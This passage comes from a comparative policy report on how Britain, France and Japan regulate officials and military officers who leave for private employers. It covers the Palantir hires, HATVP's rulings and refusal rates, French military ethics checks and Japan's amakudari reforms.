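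Rear Admiral James Parkin, a two-star officer, sought approval from the ministry instead. He left his post as "Director Develop" in June 2025 and started a consultancy in November, with STARK among four named clients. For twelve months after leaving the service, he could not advise on any programme he had worked on in that post, and for two years he needed permission for each new client. But the published entry does not bar him from advising STARK on the British market in general. Parkin started the consultancy only five months after leaving his post, whereas Sanders had been out of his for 16 months when his job became public.

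A service chief knows more than a rear admiral, which may justify some of the difference. But Parkin's knowledge was more recent, and the ministry published only his conditions, so outsiders can't check whether it took that into account.

Civilian buyers can move just as quickly. Prospect describes an official responsible for the ministry's battlefield communications projects. On 15 March 2024, this official met the person who led PA Consulting's contract on the programme, and on 22 July, with the ministry's approval, the official joined the firm as a consulting director. The official had been on the customer's side of the same contract four months earlier, though the firm may well have wanted somebody who understood the programme.

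### Intelligence officials

Outsiders can see much less of what happens to intelligence staff. The guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* tells former senior staff of the agencies to consult their department's intranet or personnel team, and names no independent reviewer. Some of this secrecy is justified, since even the title of an intelligence officer's last post may be classified, but it leaves journalists to piece together what they can.

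The best-documented recent example concerns Sir John Sawers, who led the foreign intelligence service MI6 until 2014. *The Palantir pipeline* (Young, Tucker and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that in 2019 he arranged a meeting between Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American data company Palantir, and Sir John Manzoni, then a head of the civil service. Any two-year restriction on Sawers would have ended long before. Such an introduction depends on personal standing, which may last much longer than knowledge of particular operations or plans.

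### The Palantir hires

Palantir sells software that combines and analyses large amounts of data, and the ministry is one of its main British customers. Young and colleagues counted 32 former public officials who had worked for or advised the company since 2012, and another 37 current staff who had held middle-ranking public jobs. They valued its known British government contracts between 2012 and 2025 at £670 million or more.

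The count of 32 is generous because it includes a Conservative election strategist whose consultancy Palantir hired, and several others who worked for the company only through outside firms. Palantir replied that 14 of the 32 no longer work for or with it and that six are veterans. It also said that thousands of people have worked for it in Britain over the same period, and it denied having a revolving-door strategy. Prospect, working from official filings, found six former government specialists.

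Even the lower count includes people who had been close to relevant decisions. Laurence Lee, the ministry's former second permanent secretary, helped write its AI strategy in 2022 and met Palantir at least nine times between 2021 and 2023. He now advises Karp. Young and colleagues date his appointment to 2024, while openDemocracy's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) lists him among four recruits from British defence in 2025. The other three were Damian Parmenter, a director general; Leo Docherty, a former armed forces minister; and Barnaby Kistruck, the ministry's former director of industrial strategy.

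Docherty left office in July 2024 and joined Palantir in February 2025, according to ACOBA's *Docherty, Leo* (2025). The committee acknowledged that people could reasonably be concerned about an overlap with his old job, but approved the appointment on condition that he had no dealings with the government on Palantir's behalf for two years after he left office.

Kistruck's grade put him under the ministry's own process. He left on 31 August 2025 and started at Palantir on 9 September. The ministry told him not to use inside information, "in particular" anything about the Defence Industrial Strategy "ahead of its publication". It published the strategy on 8 September, so that specific warning had lapsed before he started. The general ban on using inside information has no end date, but the limits on lobbying and contract advice lasted only until 31 August 2026. openDemocracy does not suggest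 that he did anything wrong.

In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a strategic partnership with Palantir. Its December notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), covers a three-year contract for the company's software, worth £240.6 million and running from April 2026. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* explains that the ministry used a defence and security exemption to avoid a competition. Kistruck's time-limited conditions ended five months into the contract.

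These dates do not show that Palantir won the contract because of the hires. The ministry was already using the software for military operations, and the new agreement continued its licences and support. Replacing such a system is slow and expensive, which might be enough to explain the decision. But there were no rival bids, so outsiders have little to compare the price or the decision with and cannot rule out influence from former officials.

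### Expertise or access

Many officers need a second career, and companies have legitimate reasons to offer them one. A general who knows what soldiers need from a drone can help a company build a better one, which benefits the armed forces if they buy it. Margaret Hodge, a Labour peer who once chaired Parliament's spending watchdog, told Prospect that some of this movement is useful, but she wants urgent action on the revolving door before defence spending rises much further. Palantir argues that listing veterans as revolving-door hires does them a disservice, since society has promised them the chance of a second career.

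Critics mostly accept that the expertise is real, but doubt that companies are paying for that alone. Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption told Young and colleagues that companies hire officials for privileged insight into government and the commercial advantage it brings. Both sides can point to the same evidence. Young and colleagues cite a book on military AI by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who writes that Palantir seeks out people who have used its software in public service and know the culture of its biggest customers. These people are well placed both to improve the software and to sell it to their former colleagues.

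Elizabeth David-Barrett, who directs a centre for the study of corruption at the University of Sussex, argues that the rules wrongly assume the risk begins when an official changes jobs, and that the relationship beforehand is already risky. The published records reveal little about that relationship because they begin with the application. To learn whether an officer had favoured a future employer, an investigator would need the requirements he wrote, the options he rejected and the dates of any early job discussions.

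Lord Pickles, the former ACOBA chair, described to Prospect a "cohort effect" in which officials look after colleagues who have just left and expect the next group to do the same for them. This resembles the unwritten bargain in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, and it is a particular danger when a ministry vets its own people. Pickles thought the defence ministry assessed risks better than other departments did, but that it was too close to its contractors.

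Chris Cole, of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, wants lobbying bans of at least five years, because defence contracts can take many years to arrange. Such bans would suit long programmes better than twelve-month conditions do. They would also restrict an officer hired to design equipment far less than one hired to win orders. Pickles would rather tell people on their first day in a procurement post which later jobs will be acceptable. An officer could then turn the post down, or take it knowing which companies could not hire him afterwards.

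## How does France's High Authority decide who may move to a private employer?

French officials can largely tell from the penal code which companies may not hire them, which is what Lord Pickles wanted for British officials. Since 1919 it has been a crime in France for an official to join a company that he or she recently supervised or signed contracts with. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) checks the riskiest moves in advance, and managers across the public service check the rest. A refusal from HATVP is binding, whereas the advice that British ministers receive has no basis in law.

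### A crime since 1919

The French call a move from public office into business *pantouflage*. *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), a study by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, sets out when such a move is an offence under article 432-13 of the penal code. An official commits the offence by working for, advising or investing in a company if her duties in the previous three years included supervising that company, signing or giving an opinion on a contract with it, or advising on official decisions about its operations. The ban also covers any company that shares at least 30 per cent of its capital with that company or has an exclusive contract with it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000.

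Suppose Ruth had run her coastal radar tender for a civilian ministry in Paris, and the minister had signed the contract on her recommendation. If she joined the winning company a year later, she would risk prison, because the law covers officials who give an opinion on a contract as well as those who sign it. She would run that risk even if the best radar had won and nobody had promised her anything. The law's wording seems to leave her free to join a losing bidder, since the ministry never signed a contract with it.

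In a tender, then, the offence works much like the delay that De Chiara and Schwarz favour, which applies only to officials whose decisions suited the firm. The offence is broader for inspections, because supervising a company counts whether the inspector was lenient or harsh. An official at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, briefly took part in inspecting a company's website, signed the record and later wanted to run the company's data protection compliance. In 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the move carried a criminal risk, even if the official had had little influence on the findings.

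Maïa (2026), in *Douze ans au service de l'intégrité publique*, explains that the three years run from the official's last act of supervision, even if she then stays in government. Jean Maïa, HATVP's president since April 2025, wrote this assessment of its first twelve years for the prime minister. If Ruth had moved to fisheries policy three years before leaving, the offence would no longer cover her radar tender. In Britain, the two years start on the official's last paid day, however long ago the dealings took place.

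The period was originally five years, and Parliament cut it to three in 2007. In 2013, after a scandal over the budget minister Jérôme Cahuzac, Parliament raised the penalties and extended the offence to ministers and heads of local government.

Criminal courts read the offence broadly. According to the Cour des comptes, a formal sign-off on someone else's decision can count as supervision, and an official who lets a deputy sign may still be liable. Convictions are extremely rare, so the offence matters mainly because those who vet planned moves must check for any risk of it. Maïa quotes an opinion given to the Conseil d'État in 1996, which described an official who commits this offence as guilty of "having exposed himself to gossip", not of corruption. Britain's test of "reasonable concerns" also protects appearances, but it carries no prison sentence.

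### Who checks the move

Until 2020 a single ethics commission was supposed to examine every civil servant's departure to the private sector. It received 9,080 requests in 2019 and issued 4,840 opinions. An act of 6 August 2019 abolished the commission and gave the riskiest cases to the High Authority (HATVP) and the rest to managers. Parliament had created HATVP in 2013, and it also checks the assets and interests of politicians and senior officials.

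The High Authority's president and twelve other members decide by majority vote. Half of the twelve come from the country's highest courts. Members serve a single six-year term, and nobody can dismiss them before it ends.

HATVP must rule on the plans of former ministers, members of independent regulators and the heads of the largest local authorities. It must also rule on the plans of officials in the most exposed posts, including ministers' advisers, directors of central government departments, hospital directors and others who have to file a declaration of interests. These groups total about 15,000 people. Military officers have a separate ethics commission.

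An official always applies to her employer first. If her post is on HATVP's list, the employer has 15 days to send the file to HATVP, which has two months to give its opinion. The employer then has another 15 days to decide, so Ruth could wait about three months. If HATVP missed its deadline, its silence would count as approval, but Maïa reports that this has never happened.

If Ruth's post is not on the list, her manager has two months to decide. A manager who seriously doubts that the new job is compatible with Ruth's old one must consult the organisation's ethics officer, who may be one person or a panel. If that does not settle the doubt, the manager asks HATVP. Whoever decides, Ruth must apply again each time she changes jobs in the three years after she leaves.

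Managers seldom make these optional referrals, which led to only 27 opinions in 2025, or 4.5 per cent of HATVP's opinions on officials. In 2024, they accounted for 44 per cent of its refusals of moves to the private sector. Maïa suspects that some managers already knew the answer and wanted somebody else to deliver the bad news. Letting colleagues decide has the same weakness in Britain, but French managers can at least turn to an outside body.

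The law is narrower for ministers than for officials. It covers a former minister who becomes self-employed or takes paid work in a business or a commercially run public body, while the rules for officials can also cover associations. According to HATVP's *Rapport d’activité 2025*, HATVP concluded that it had no power to examine a former minister's plan to join the Fondation Engie, an energy company's foundation, because the foundation sells no services and therefore isn't a business.

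### How HATVP reaches an opinion

HATVP first considers the criminal risk. The Conseil d'État ruled in 2020 that HATVP must assess whether the move could be a crime, but does not have to establish whether it would be one. The ruling also requires HATVP to decide in a way that keeps both the official and the government out of trouble. HATVP relies mostly on signed statements by the official and her managers about her past dealings with the company, and at least one file in three needs more detail when it arrives.

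The Cour des comptes gives several examples of HATVP's decisions. HATVP refused to let the head of a large port join a food logistics company because he had taken part in the port's decision to sell the company land. It also refused to let a city's top manager join a group of private clinics that planned to build in the city. HATVP reasoned that the manager must have known about the plan, because one of his deputies had approved the papers for the council's votes on it. But it let a minister's transport adviser join a company that had received public subsidies, because she had played no part in awarding them.

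If HATVP finds no criminal risk, it considers whether the move would compromise the independence, neutrality or normal working of the official's old service. It checks whether she dealt so closely with the company that people could reasonably doubt her impartiality in office, and whether she could use the influence of her old post to get favours or information from former colleagues. HATVP seldom refuses a move on these grounds alone, but it did stop the former president of an independent authority from working for that authority as a freelance expert. The authority might have chosen him to stay on good terms with him, and the companies he assessed might not have trusted the result.

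HATVP can then approve the move, approve it with reservations or issue an incompatibility opinion, which forbids it. The official's public employer must follow a refusal or any reservations, but may be stricter than HATVP. HATVP also notifies the company that wants to hire the official.

Most reservations bar the person from approaching particular people or offices. A minister's former adviser may not approach the minister, or colleagues from the minister's office who are still in public service, for three years after they stopped working together. An ambassador who joins a company may not approach their old embassy, their main contacts in the foreign ministry or the host country's government. The British lobbying ban usually covers the whole government but lasts two years at most. If Ruth took her new job in France, she might be free to lobby a ministry she had never worked with, but the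 ban on approaching her old office would last longer than in Britain.

Officials who become consultants are harder to restrict, because their future clients aren't yet known. HATVP tells them not to accept as a client any company they dealt with in office during the previous three years. It also advises former ministers to consult it again before they accept a client from a sector they were responsible for.

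France has no general waiting period, but an incompatibility opinion has a similar effect for a single employer, because the criminal risk lasts until three years after the official's last relevant act. This can still restrict a specialist heavily. The Cour des comptes points out that some senior officials have had relevant dealings with most of the companies in their field, which leaves them few employers they can join.

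### Appeals and penalties

People can challenge refusals and reservations before the Conseil d'État. It gave seven rulings on HATVP opinions in 2025, upholding five and annulling two. One annulment followed from a constitutional ruling on penalties, and the other concerned the meaning of "contract" in the offence that covers conflicts of interest during public service. Neither was based on the offence of joining a company one has overseen. In a 2023 case, the court upheld HATVP's objection to Cédric O, a former digital minister, joining a technology company's board.

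The court's support gives HATVP's refusals an authority that ACOBA's never had. In February 2025, however, the Conseil d'État repeated that HATVP's task is to assess and prevent a risk. The Cour des comptes reads this as encouraging HATVP to look for reservations that would remove the risk while still allowing the official to take the job.

The penalties for ignoring an opinion depend on who ignores it. If a former minister does, HATVP can ask for an explanation, publish a special report in the government's official journal and send the file to prosecutors. It published such a report in 2018 on Fleur Pellerin, a former culture minister. A serving official faces disciplinary proceedings, a retired one can lose up to 20 per cent of their pension for three years, and contract staff who have returned to a public job can be dismissed without notice or severance pay. Anyone who withholds information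 that HATVP needs can go to prison for a year.

Discipline is a more serious threat in France than it first appears, because officials who plan to return to government have a career to protect. Career civil servants who join a company usually take leave instead of resigning, and can spend up to ten years of their careers on such leave. The Cour des comptes found that 22 per cent of graduates of ENA, the former school for senior officials, had spent time in the private sector, but only 8 per cent had left government for good.

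Contract staff have much less reason to comply because their tie to the government ends with the contract. The foreign ministry told the auditors that very few of them seek approval before joining a company, despite many reminders. Those who broke the rules could not return to a public job for three years, but the Constitutional Council struck down this ban in January 2025 because it applied automatically, whatever the circumstances. The Council gave Parliament a year to write a new rule, but by May 2026 there was none.

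The special sanctions apply to people who ignore HATVP's opinions, but not to those who ignore a manager's decision. A manager who discovers a flagrant breach can report a suspected crime to prosecutors, but cannot impose a lesser penalty.

### How often HATVP refuses

HATVP's *Chiffres clefs 2025* counts 641 opinions in 2025, more than 60 per cent of them on moves to the private sector. Most of the others concerned people entering government from business. Of all the cases it decided on their merits, HATVP approved about 77 per cent with reservations and 20 per cent without, and refused 3 per cent.

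These overall figures understate how strict HATVP was with leavers, because they include people entering government, none of whom it refused. Of the 369 moves to the private sector that it ruled on, it approved 78.6 per cent with reservations and 16.5 per cent without, and refused 4.9 per cent, or about 18. It refused three of the 30 plans by former ministers. Opinions on departures took an average of 46.8 days, up from 42.1 in 2024. HATVP attributes the increase to the growing number of these cases and to their complexity.

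The refusal rate used to be higher, as figures from the Cour des comptes for earlier years show.

| Year | Officials' departures decided on the merits | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 108 | 13 | 12% |
| 2021 | 153 | 14 | 9% |
| 2022 | 287 | 17 | 6% |
| 2023 | 228 | 15 | 7% |
| 2025 (including former ministers) | 369 | about 18 | 5% |

For 2024, Maïa gives only a combined rate for moves in both directions, which was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 2023 and 3 per cent in 2025.

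The number of refusals has barely changed since 2020, while the number of cases has more than tripled. Changes of government are a simpler explanation than increased leniency at HATVP, though that is also possible. France went through several governments in 2024 and 2025. Each change sends many ministers' advisers into the private sector, and HATVP can usually deal with their contacts through reservations rather than refusals.

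Refusal figures also leave out people who never apply. The Cour des comptes found that officials who supervise companies generally know how hard it will be to join one, and that some drop their plans after talking to an ethics officer. Others misunderstand the rules and give up a job that HATVP would have approved. Nobody has counted either group, so a low refusal rate could mean that the system deters bad moves, that it deters good ones or that it lets too much through.

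### Beyond HATVP's own cases

The Cour des comptes tried to find out how many people move between the public and private sectors, but the government could not provide a figure. The best available estimate, about 10,000 people a year, dates from 2019, and the auditors could not update it. If about that many people still leave for the private sector each year, HATVP rules on fewer than one in 25 departures.

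The auditors looked at five ministries, 42 local authorities and related bodies, and 15 hospitals. They judged the checks in central government fairly effective and those in local government still incomplete, while most hospitals had none. They traced 49 hospital managers who had gone on leave. A third of these managers said they had worked for a private employer within three years, but the auditors found proof of a proper check only in the two cases that had to go to HATVP. Between 2021 and 2023 the whole hospital service referred just 15 departures to HATVP.

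Managers rarely refuse their own colleagues either, but they do sometimes, and much more often in some places than in others. In 2023 the economic and finance ministries, excluding their headquarters, refused two of 216 requests, while the office that manages the state's civil engineers refused three of 16. Between 2021 and 2023 an interior ministry directorate for senior staff refused four of 26. These numbers are small, and the engineers may have been refused more often because they were more likely to have worked with the companies that wanted to hire them.

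In some elite groups, a job in business is an ordinary part of the career. In January 2024, 29 per cent of the state's mining engineers and 27 per cent of its finance inspectors were working in the private sector, compared with about 10 per cent across the senior services that the auditors examined. About a third of the ministers' advisers who had come from the private sector went back to it afterwards.

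### Can anyone police the reservations?

HATVP attaches reservations to almost four out of five departures, so the system depends heavily on whether people obey them. The Cour des comptes called the follow-up on compliance haphazard. Ministries have no power to investigate people who have left. HATVP followed up just over 40 cases in 2023, chosen for their sensitivity. One member of staff coordinated this work alongside other duties.

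HATVP largely accepts the criticism. It can require explanations and documents from the former official, but it has no legal right to demand information from her old ministry or new employer. In 2025 it set up a unit to search public sources, partly to check whether people follow its opinions.

Such searches can reveal a new job, a conference speech or a consultancy's list of clients, so they can show that somebody has ignored a refusal, but not that Ruth has phoned a former colleague. HATVP also runs France's register of lobbyists, where organisations must name the staff who lobby for them. The entries list only the categories of officials contacted, so the register might show that Ruth lobbies, but not that she lobbied her old office.

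Her former colleagues would know, however, and French reservations often identify the people or offices she must not approach. The Treasury posts a table of reservations on its internal website so that all its staff can see who may not contact them. The foreign ministry told the auditors that it would circulate a similar list to ministers' advisers. This is probably the cheapest form of monitoring, and the Cour des comptes wants such registers throughout the public service. With a register, nobody who took Ruth's call could claim not to know about the restriction, but the monitoring would still fail where colleagues protect each other, as Pickles believed British officials do.

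HATVP published nearly 200 opinions in 2025. Its policy is to publish every opinion on former ministers, ministers' advisers and the president's staff, sometimes as anonymous summaries. When an opinion names the person, journalists can compare the reservations HATVP set with what that person does next. HATVP does not normally publish refusals in full unless the person talks about the case or goes to court, so outsiders learn less about why it refuses a move.

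The auditors also recommended that every departing official sign a promise to respect the reservations and pass them on to the new employer. The state's mining engineers already sign one. The auditors asked HATVP to check reservations systematically, starting with the most important, and to let officials request a hearing before its members.

Maïa goes further on HATVP's powers, proposing that it be able to demand information from ministries and private companies, with a daily fine for those who refuse. He also asks Parliament to create a new penalty for contract staff who ignore the rules. He wants a stronger national network of ethics officers, who currently do not automatically learn what HATVP decided in cases they advised on. He would eventually like managers to handle more cases themselves, but thinks many are not ready.

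Maïa would also narrow the offence. It now treats some public bodies as private companies if they compete in a market, which can block moves within the state. He suggests that Parliament consider exempting public establishments, a category that includes the state's export promotion agency. He also wants to replace the 30 per cent shareholding test, which he considers arbitrary, with one aimed at people who join a related company to get round the ban. These changes would let HATVP concentrate on moves that could benefit a private employer, but they would not help Ruth join the company that won her tender.

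Some of the people Maïa consulted regretted that HATVP refuses so few moves. Others thought it blocked too many over theoretical risks and should let officials decide for themselves whether to risk prosecution. He replies that the check also protects the government's reputation and public trust, which an official has no right to endanger.

The power to question employers would make the biggest difference to the reservations. HATVP could ask the radar company for records of Ruth's meetings and her work on bids, and the company would be unwise to falsify them because it sells to the state. The records would still not show a private call to an old friend at the ministry.

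## What happens when French officers, arms engineers and security officials leave for industry?

When French soldiers want to join a company, a separate ethics commission, not HATVP, reviews their plans, and the defence minister decides. Civilians in the defence ministry follow the general procedure, in which HATVP rules on those in the most exposed posts and managers deal with the rest.

Article 432-13 of the penal code makes it an offence for soldiers, as well as officials, to join a company they have recently overseen. The defence code also bans holding a compromising interest in such a company, even through somebody else. This ban applies during service and for three years afterwards, according to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

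### The military ethics commission

In 2015, the government described the commission's work in its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 83516*. Soldiers who want paid private work must tell the defence minister, or the interior minister if they belong to the gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The minister has two months to decide and must consult the commission first.

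A member of the Conseil d'État chaired the commission. The other members were four generals, the ministry's head of personnel, a member of its inspectorate, a senior magistrate from the national audit court and one person appointed for their expertise. Six of the nine came from the armed forces or the ministry. Two more members joined for cases involving gendarmes.

In another answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that this membership and the use of votes ensured impartiality. It also confirmed that the commission only advises. A minister can therefore overrule the military commission, but not a refusal by HATVP. If Ruth had run her radar tender as a French naval officer, the minister who signed the contract could also have decided whether she could join the winning company.

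The commission examined 326 files in 2014 and gave an opinion on the merits in 268 of them.

| Rank | Opinions on the merits | In favour | In favour, with reservations | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals and admirals | 49 | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| Senior officers, up to colonel | 76 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| Junior officers | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-commissioned officers | 66 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Other ranks | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
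| Total | 268 | 249 | 15 | 4 |

Two of the four negative opinions rejected a plan only in its existing form. The commission considered 55 generals' files the year before, according to another answer in the Assemblée nationale's records. It cleared 41, attached reservations to ten, opposed one and found three outside its remit because the new employer did not count as a private company.

These figures are more than a decade old, and they cover the commission's opinions, not the ministers' decisions. They suggest that the commission examined generals closely and cleared almost everybody else. Light scrutiny makes sense for a corporal who wants to drive lorries, but it is less reassuring for colonels and their naval equivalents, who may know a supplier's prices and technical problems better than a general does.

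HATVP attached reservations to almost four in five departures in 2025, while the military commission did so for fewer than three in ten generals in 2014. HATVP is likely to set more conditions because it mostly sees people from exposed posts, but the reservations also seem to have differed in content. The government described the commission's reservations as alerting people to the criminal risk they might face, whereas HATVP's usually name the offices or people a leaver must not approach.

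The commission met 13 times in 2014, averaging about 25 files a meeting, and interviewed 16 soldiers. Its running costs that year were about €35,000, or just over €100 a file. Most of the files were probably simple, but on that budget the commission must have relied largely on what applicants and their superiors told it.

### The arms engineers

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the state's arms procurement agency, manages weapons programmes, tests equipment and signs the contracts. The engineers of its armament corps hold military rank, so the military rules apply to them. Their skills suit a small group of companies, including Thales (radars), Dassault (fighter aircraft), Safran (engines) and MBDA (missiles). They may move to business less often than the state's mining engineers do, because the companies that most want to hire them are often the ones the penal code bars them from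 joining.

French politicians have defended this recruitment. When parliament debated a rule to stop soldiers from selling their skills abroad, some proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale so that the rule would not make it harder for French arms companies to hire soldiers. They argued that these companies depend on exports and already need state licences both to operate and to sell abroad. Parliament exempted licensed arms makers from the rule, but not from the ordinary offence.

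The state also has an unusually large part in running the industry. *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), which updates the defence budget to 2030, directs the armed forces to favour French suppliers wherever possible. It allows the ministry to place a commissioner in any company with a defence contract, and the commissioner can attend board meetings and demand financial and technical papers. Companies that negotiate a contract without competition must open their cost accounts to officials if asked. When a company exports equipment that the state paid to develop, the state can recover up to the full amount it invested.

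A company in this position needs people who understand the ministry, and the ministry needs some staff who understand how factories work so that it can check costs properly. Few people can learn both without working on both sides. This is the best argument for letting arms engineers move, and it is stronger in France than in a country that buys most of its weapons abroad.

But an engineer who checks a sole supplier's costs can do it a very large favour, and there is no rival bidder to notice. The new commissioners will learn a company's plans at its board meetings. Because they supervise the company, joining it within three years would presumably be a crime. After that they would be free to join, even if the weapons programmes they had overseen still had decades to run. France plans to raise defence spending from 2 per cent of national income in 2025 to at least 2.5 per cent in 2030, so the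 number of officers and engineers with recent dealings to declare will probably grow.

### A police officer and a football club

A case from outside the arms industry shows that even a little contact with a company can block a move. The Conseil d'État's *n° 488100* (2025), decided on 6 June, concerned a junior officer in the Nantes police intelligence service. He had asked for leave from June 2023 to become director of safety and security at FC Nantes, the city's professional football club.

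The officer led his service's work on hooliganism. Before the club's matches, he assessed the risk of disorder and suggested how the police should manage the crowd and where to set up security perimeters. The state could use his suggestions when it drew up agreements under which the club repaid some of the cost of policing its matches.

The prefect in charge of security in western France consulted the police ethics officer and refused the request in April 2023. In June a judge in Rennes suspended the refusal and gave the prefect a month to reconsider. The prefect then asked HATVP for an opinion, and it issued one of incompatibility on 11 July. It found a substantial risk that the officer would commit the offence in article 432-13, because his advice could have contributed to the agreements between the state and the club.

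He complained to the Conseil d'État that HATVP had not heard his side before deciding, and that it had in effect banned officials from working for any company they had met through their jobs. The court rejected both complaints. It found that HATVP had no duty to hear his side first, and had in any case warned him on 30 June that it might refuse and invited his comments. It also found that HATVP had based its opinion on the work he actually did.

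Nothing in the ruling suggests that the officer had done the club a favour or signed a contract with it. If advice on crowd control can count because it might influence an agreement about costs, an engineer who writes the technical requirements for a radar is plainly at risk too, even if someone else runs the tender. The British official who joined PA Consulting had met the leader of its contract on his programme four months earlier. His ministry approved the move, but in France he would probably have risked prosecution.

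The ruling came two years after the officer had hoped to start. By then the club had presumably hired somebody else, and a three-year ban counted from his planned departure would have had one year left. An appeal this slow can clarify the law for other people but does little to help the person who wants the job.

### Pilots and foreign employers

Most fighter pilots have never bought anything for the state, so the offence of joining a supplier does not affect them. But a foreign air force may pay well for what they know. *Rapport d'information* (Jacques, Chenevard and Saint-Pasteur, 2025), a parliamentary review of the 2023 military programming law, describes repeated attempts by rival states to recruit soldiers in France, Britain and the United States. Their targets included pilots of the Rafale, France's main combat aircraft.

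Article 42 of the 2023 law requires soldiers and civilians who have held certain sensitive posts to declare any foreign defence or security work before they start it. The duty lasts ten years after they leave the post. The list of posts is secret, but the Ministère de la Défense's *Circulaire relative au contrôle préalable de l'exercice d'activités* (2024) lists the fields covered, which include nuclear deterrence, submarine warfare, cyber defence, intelligence and special forces. The duty also covers people who work for a French company if their job serves its foreign customers, so the exemption for licensed arms makers matters a lot to the industry.

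Applicants must submit the declaration at least two months before the job begins. The minister's office passes it to the intelligence services. The minister can take an extra month to decide a difficult case, but if he doesn't respond by the deadline, the applicant may take the job. To refuse, he must find that the job could reveal know-how used in military operations and that this would harm the fundamental interests of the nation. Before he refuses, the applicant can put their case in writing and in person.

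Applicants state on the form when and how the employer first contacted them, who took part in the recruitment and what they told the recruiters about their career. France collects this information to catch foreign recruiters. British records of job applications rarely cover these early contacts.

Anyone who takes a job without declaring it, or after a refusal, faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The employment contract is void. The ministry can also withhold up to half of the person's pension while the work continues, for at most ten years, and take away their decorations.

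By September 2025 the minister's office had asked the ministry's security service for an opinion in only four cases, and the foreign intelligence service had helped with two files. Jacques and colleagues think the law and the publicity around it probably deterred people. The penalties make that plausible, but a pilot who secretly takes a foreign contract doesn't generate a file either, so the number might also be low because people are ignoring the rule. Some may not know that it applies to them. It covers anyone who has held a listed post at any time since January 2014, and the ministry has had to trace and write to those who have already left.

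Parliament copied the idea in *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026*. From 1 January 2027, people with critical scientific or technical knowledge who work in protected research zones will have to declare relevant foreign work for five years after leaving. Employers must draw up a list of these people, and the government must tell each person it selects. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers are exempt.

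The minister can block a scientist's job only if the knowledge could be diverted to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction and its disclosure would harm fundamental national interests. Work for European Union governments and for companies based in the Union is exempt, unless outsiders control the company. The exemption also covers secondments to international organisations that France belongs to and has put on an approved list. In *Amendement n°AE2*, Le Grip (2026) explained that the government had modelled the duty on the military one. She proposed the same maximum of five years in prison. Her amendment passed, but the final law sets the maximum at three years.

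### Lobbying for a foreign power

These duties protect secrets and skills, while *Loi no 2024-850 du 25 juillet 2024* (2024) deals with the use of contacts. Under this law, when a former minister, a former member of an independent regulator or a former head of a large local authority wants a private job, HATVP now also considers whether they might try to influence French decisions or public opinion on behalf of a foreign power. For this risk, they must apply to HATVP for five years after leaving office, compared with three years for the other risks.

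HATVP assessed this risk in 30 cases in 2025 and refused none on that ground, though it warned some people to be careful. It considers 30 cases too few to draw lessons from. The check does not cover civil servants, though HATVP says it could be useful for some of them, such as ambassadors.

French rules only partly cover retired generals. Suppose one agrees to introduce a foreign drone company to his old colleagues in Paris. If he once held a listed post, he must declare such work for ten years, but the minister can forbid it only if the general might reveal operational know-how. The penal code bars him from joining the company only if he dealt with it while serving, and that ban ends after three years.

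## What is amakudari, and what did Japan's reforms change?

Amakudari ("descent from heaven") is the Japanese practice of officials retiring into posts in industry, universities or public bodies, often with their ministry's help. Ministries traditionally negotiated with employers on behalf of their staff, whereas British and French rules deal mainly with people who find their own jobs. A reform passed in 2007 tried to stop ministries from negotiating these jobs. It also dropped an older ban on joining closely connected companies, so a Japanese civil servant can now lawfully start work for a company she oversaw as soon as she leaves office.

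### Why ministries found jobs for their staff

Amakudari grew out of the way ministries manage careers. Elite recruits who join a ministry in the same year are promoted largely by seniority, and there are fewer posts at each higher rank. *Getting to the Root of Amakudari* (Kato, 2017) explains that, by custom, these recruits retire by their late fifties, around the time one of them becomes administrative vice-minister, the ministry's most senior official.

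Officials who leave at that age have poor job prospects without their ministry's help, because large Japanese employers have tended to hire people for life and ministries train generalists with little specialist expertise to offer. Kato argues that without a tacit promise of a later job, the most able officials would leave in their twenties or thirties, when other employers would pay most for them. *大学と文部科学省との関係* (山本 [Yamamoto], 2018), a study of the education ministry's relations with universities, describes a personnel system that ran from recruitment to a last job at around 70.

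Ministries benefited too. Early departures made room for younger staff, and the prospect of a good final job kept people loyal. Yamamoto suggests that the education ministry also found it easier to carry out its policies when its former officials held posts in the universities that had to follow those policies.

Suppose Ruth had joined a civilian ministry in Tokyo after university and later run her coastal radar tender there. She is 57, and someone from her year is about to become vice-minister. The ministry's personnel division rings the company that won the tender, describes her career and asks what post it could offer. Ruth may never have done the company a favour, or even wanted to work there. The company may agree because it hopes for goodwill in the next tender or is afraid to refuse.

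Such pressure was one reason for the reform. *国家公務員が知っておかなければならない「再就職に関する規制」と「再就職情報の届出制度」* (2026), a guide for officials by the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs (内閣人事局), says the present rules followed severe public criticism of ministries that used their budgets and powers to press employers to hire their retirees.

Amakudari does not require a specific favour, unlike the bargain in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. A company can hire a retired official every few years and hope the ministry will treat it favourably in general, so an investigator may find no single decision to examine. The ministry also decides who gets the good posts. Yamamoto argues that serving officials watch what happens to their seniors and learn to respect the ministry's wishes, even while posted elsewhere.

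### From banning jobs to banning deals

Before the reform, officials could not join a private company within two years of leaving office if they had been closely connected with it in their last five years of service. *国家公務員の再就職状況* (Ogawa 小川, 2017), a set of panels that an opposition politician showed to a parliamentary committee, summarises this rule. Ministries could find posts for their staff, and officials could look for jobs while still in office.

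The new rules took effect on 31 December 2008 and reversed this approach. They regulate how a person gets a job and how she uses her contacts afterwards, but they don't bar her from any employer. If Ruth leaves without having discussed a job with the radar company, she can apply to it the next day, whereas in France she would risk prison for the same move.

This is easier on honest specialists, who can use their skills right away. It is also much harder to enforce, because only a few people know whether her ministry rang the company first.

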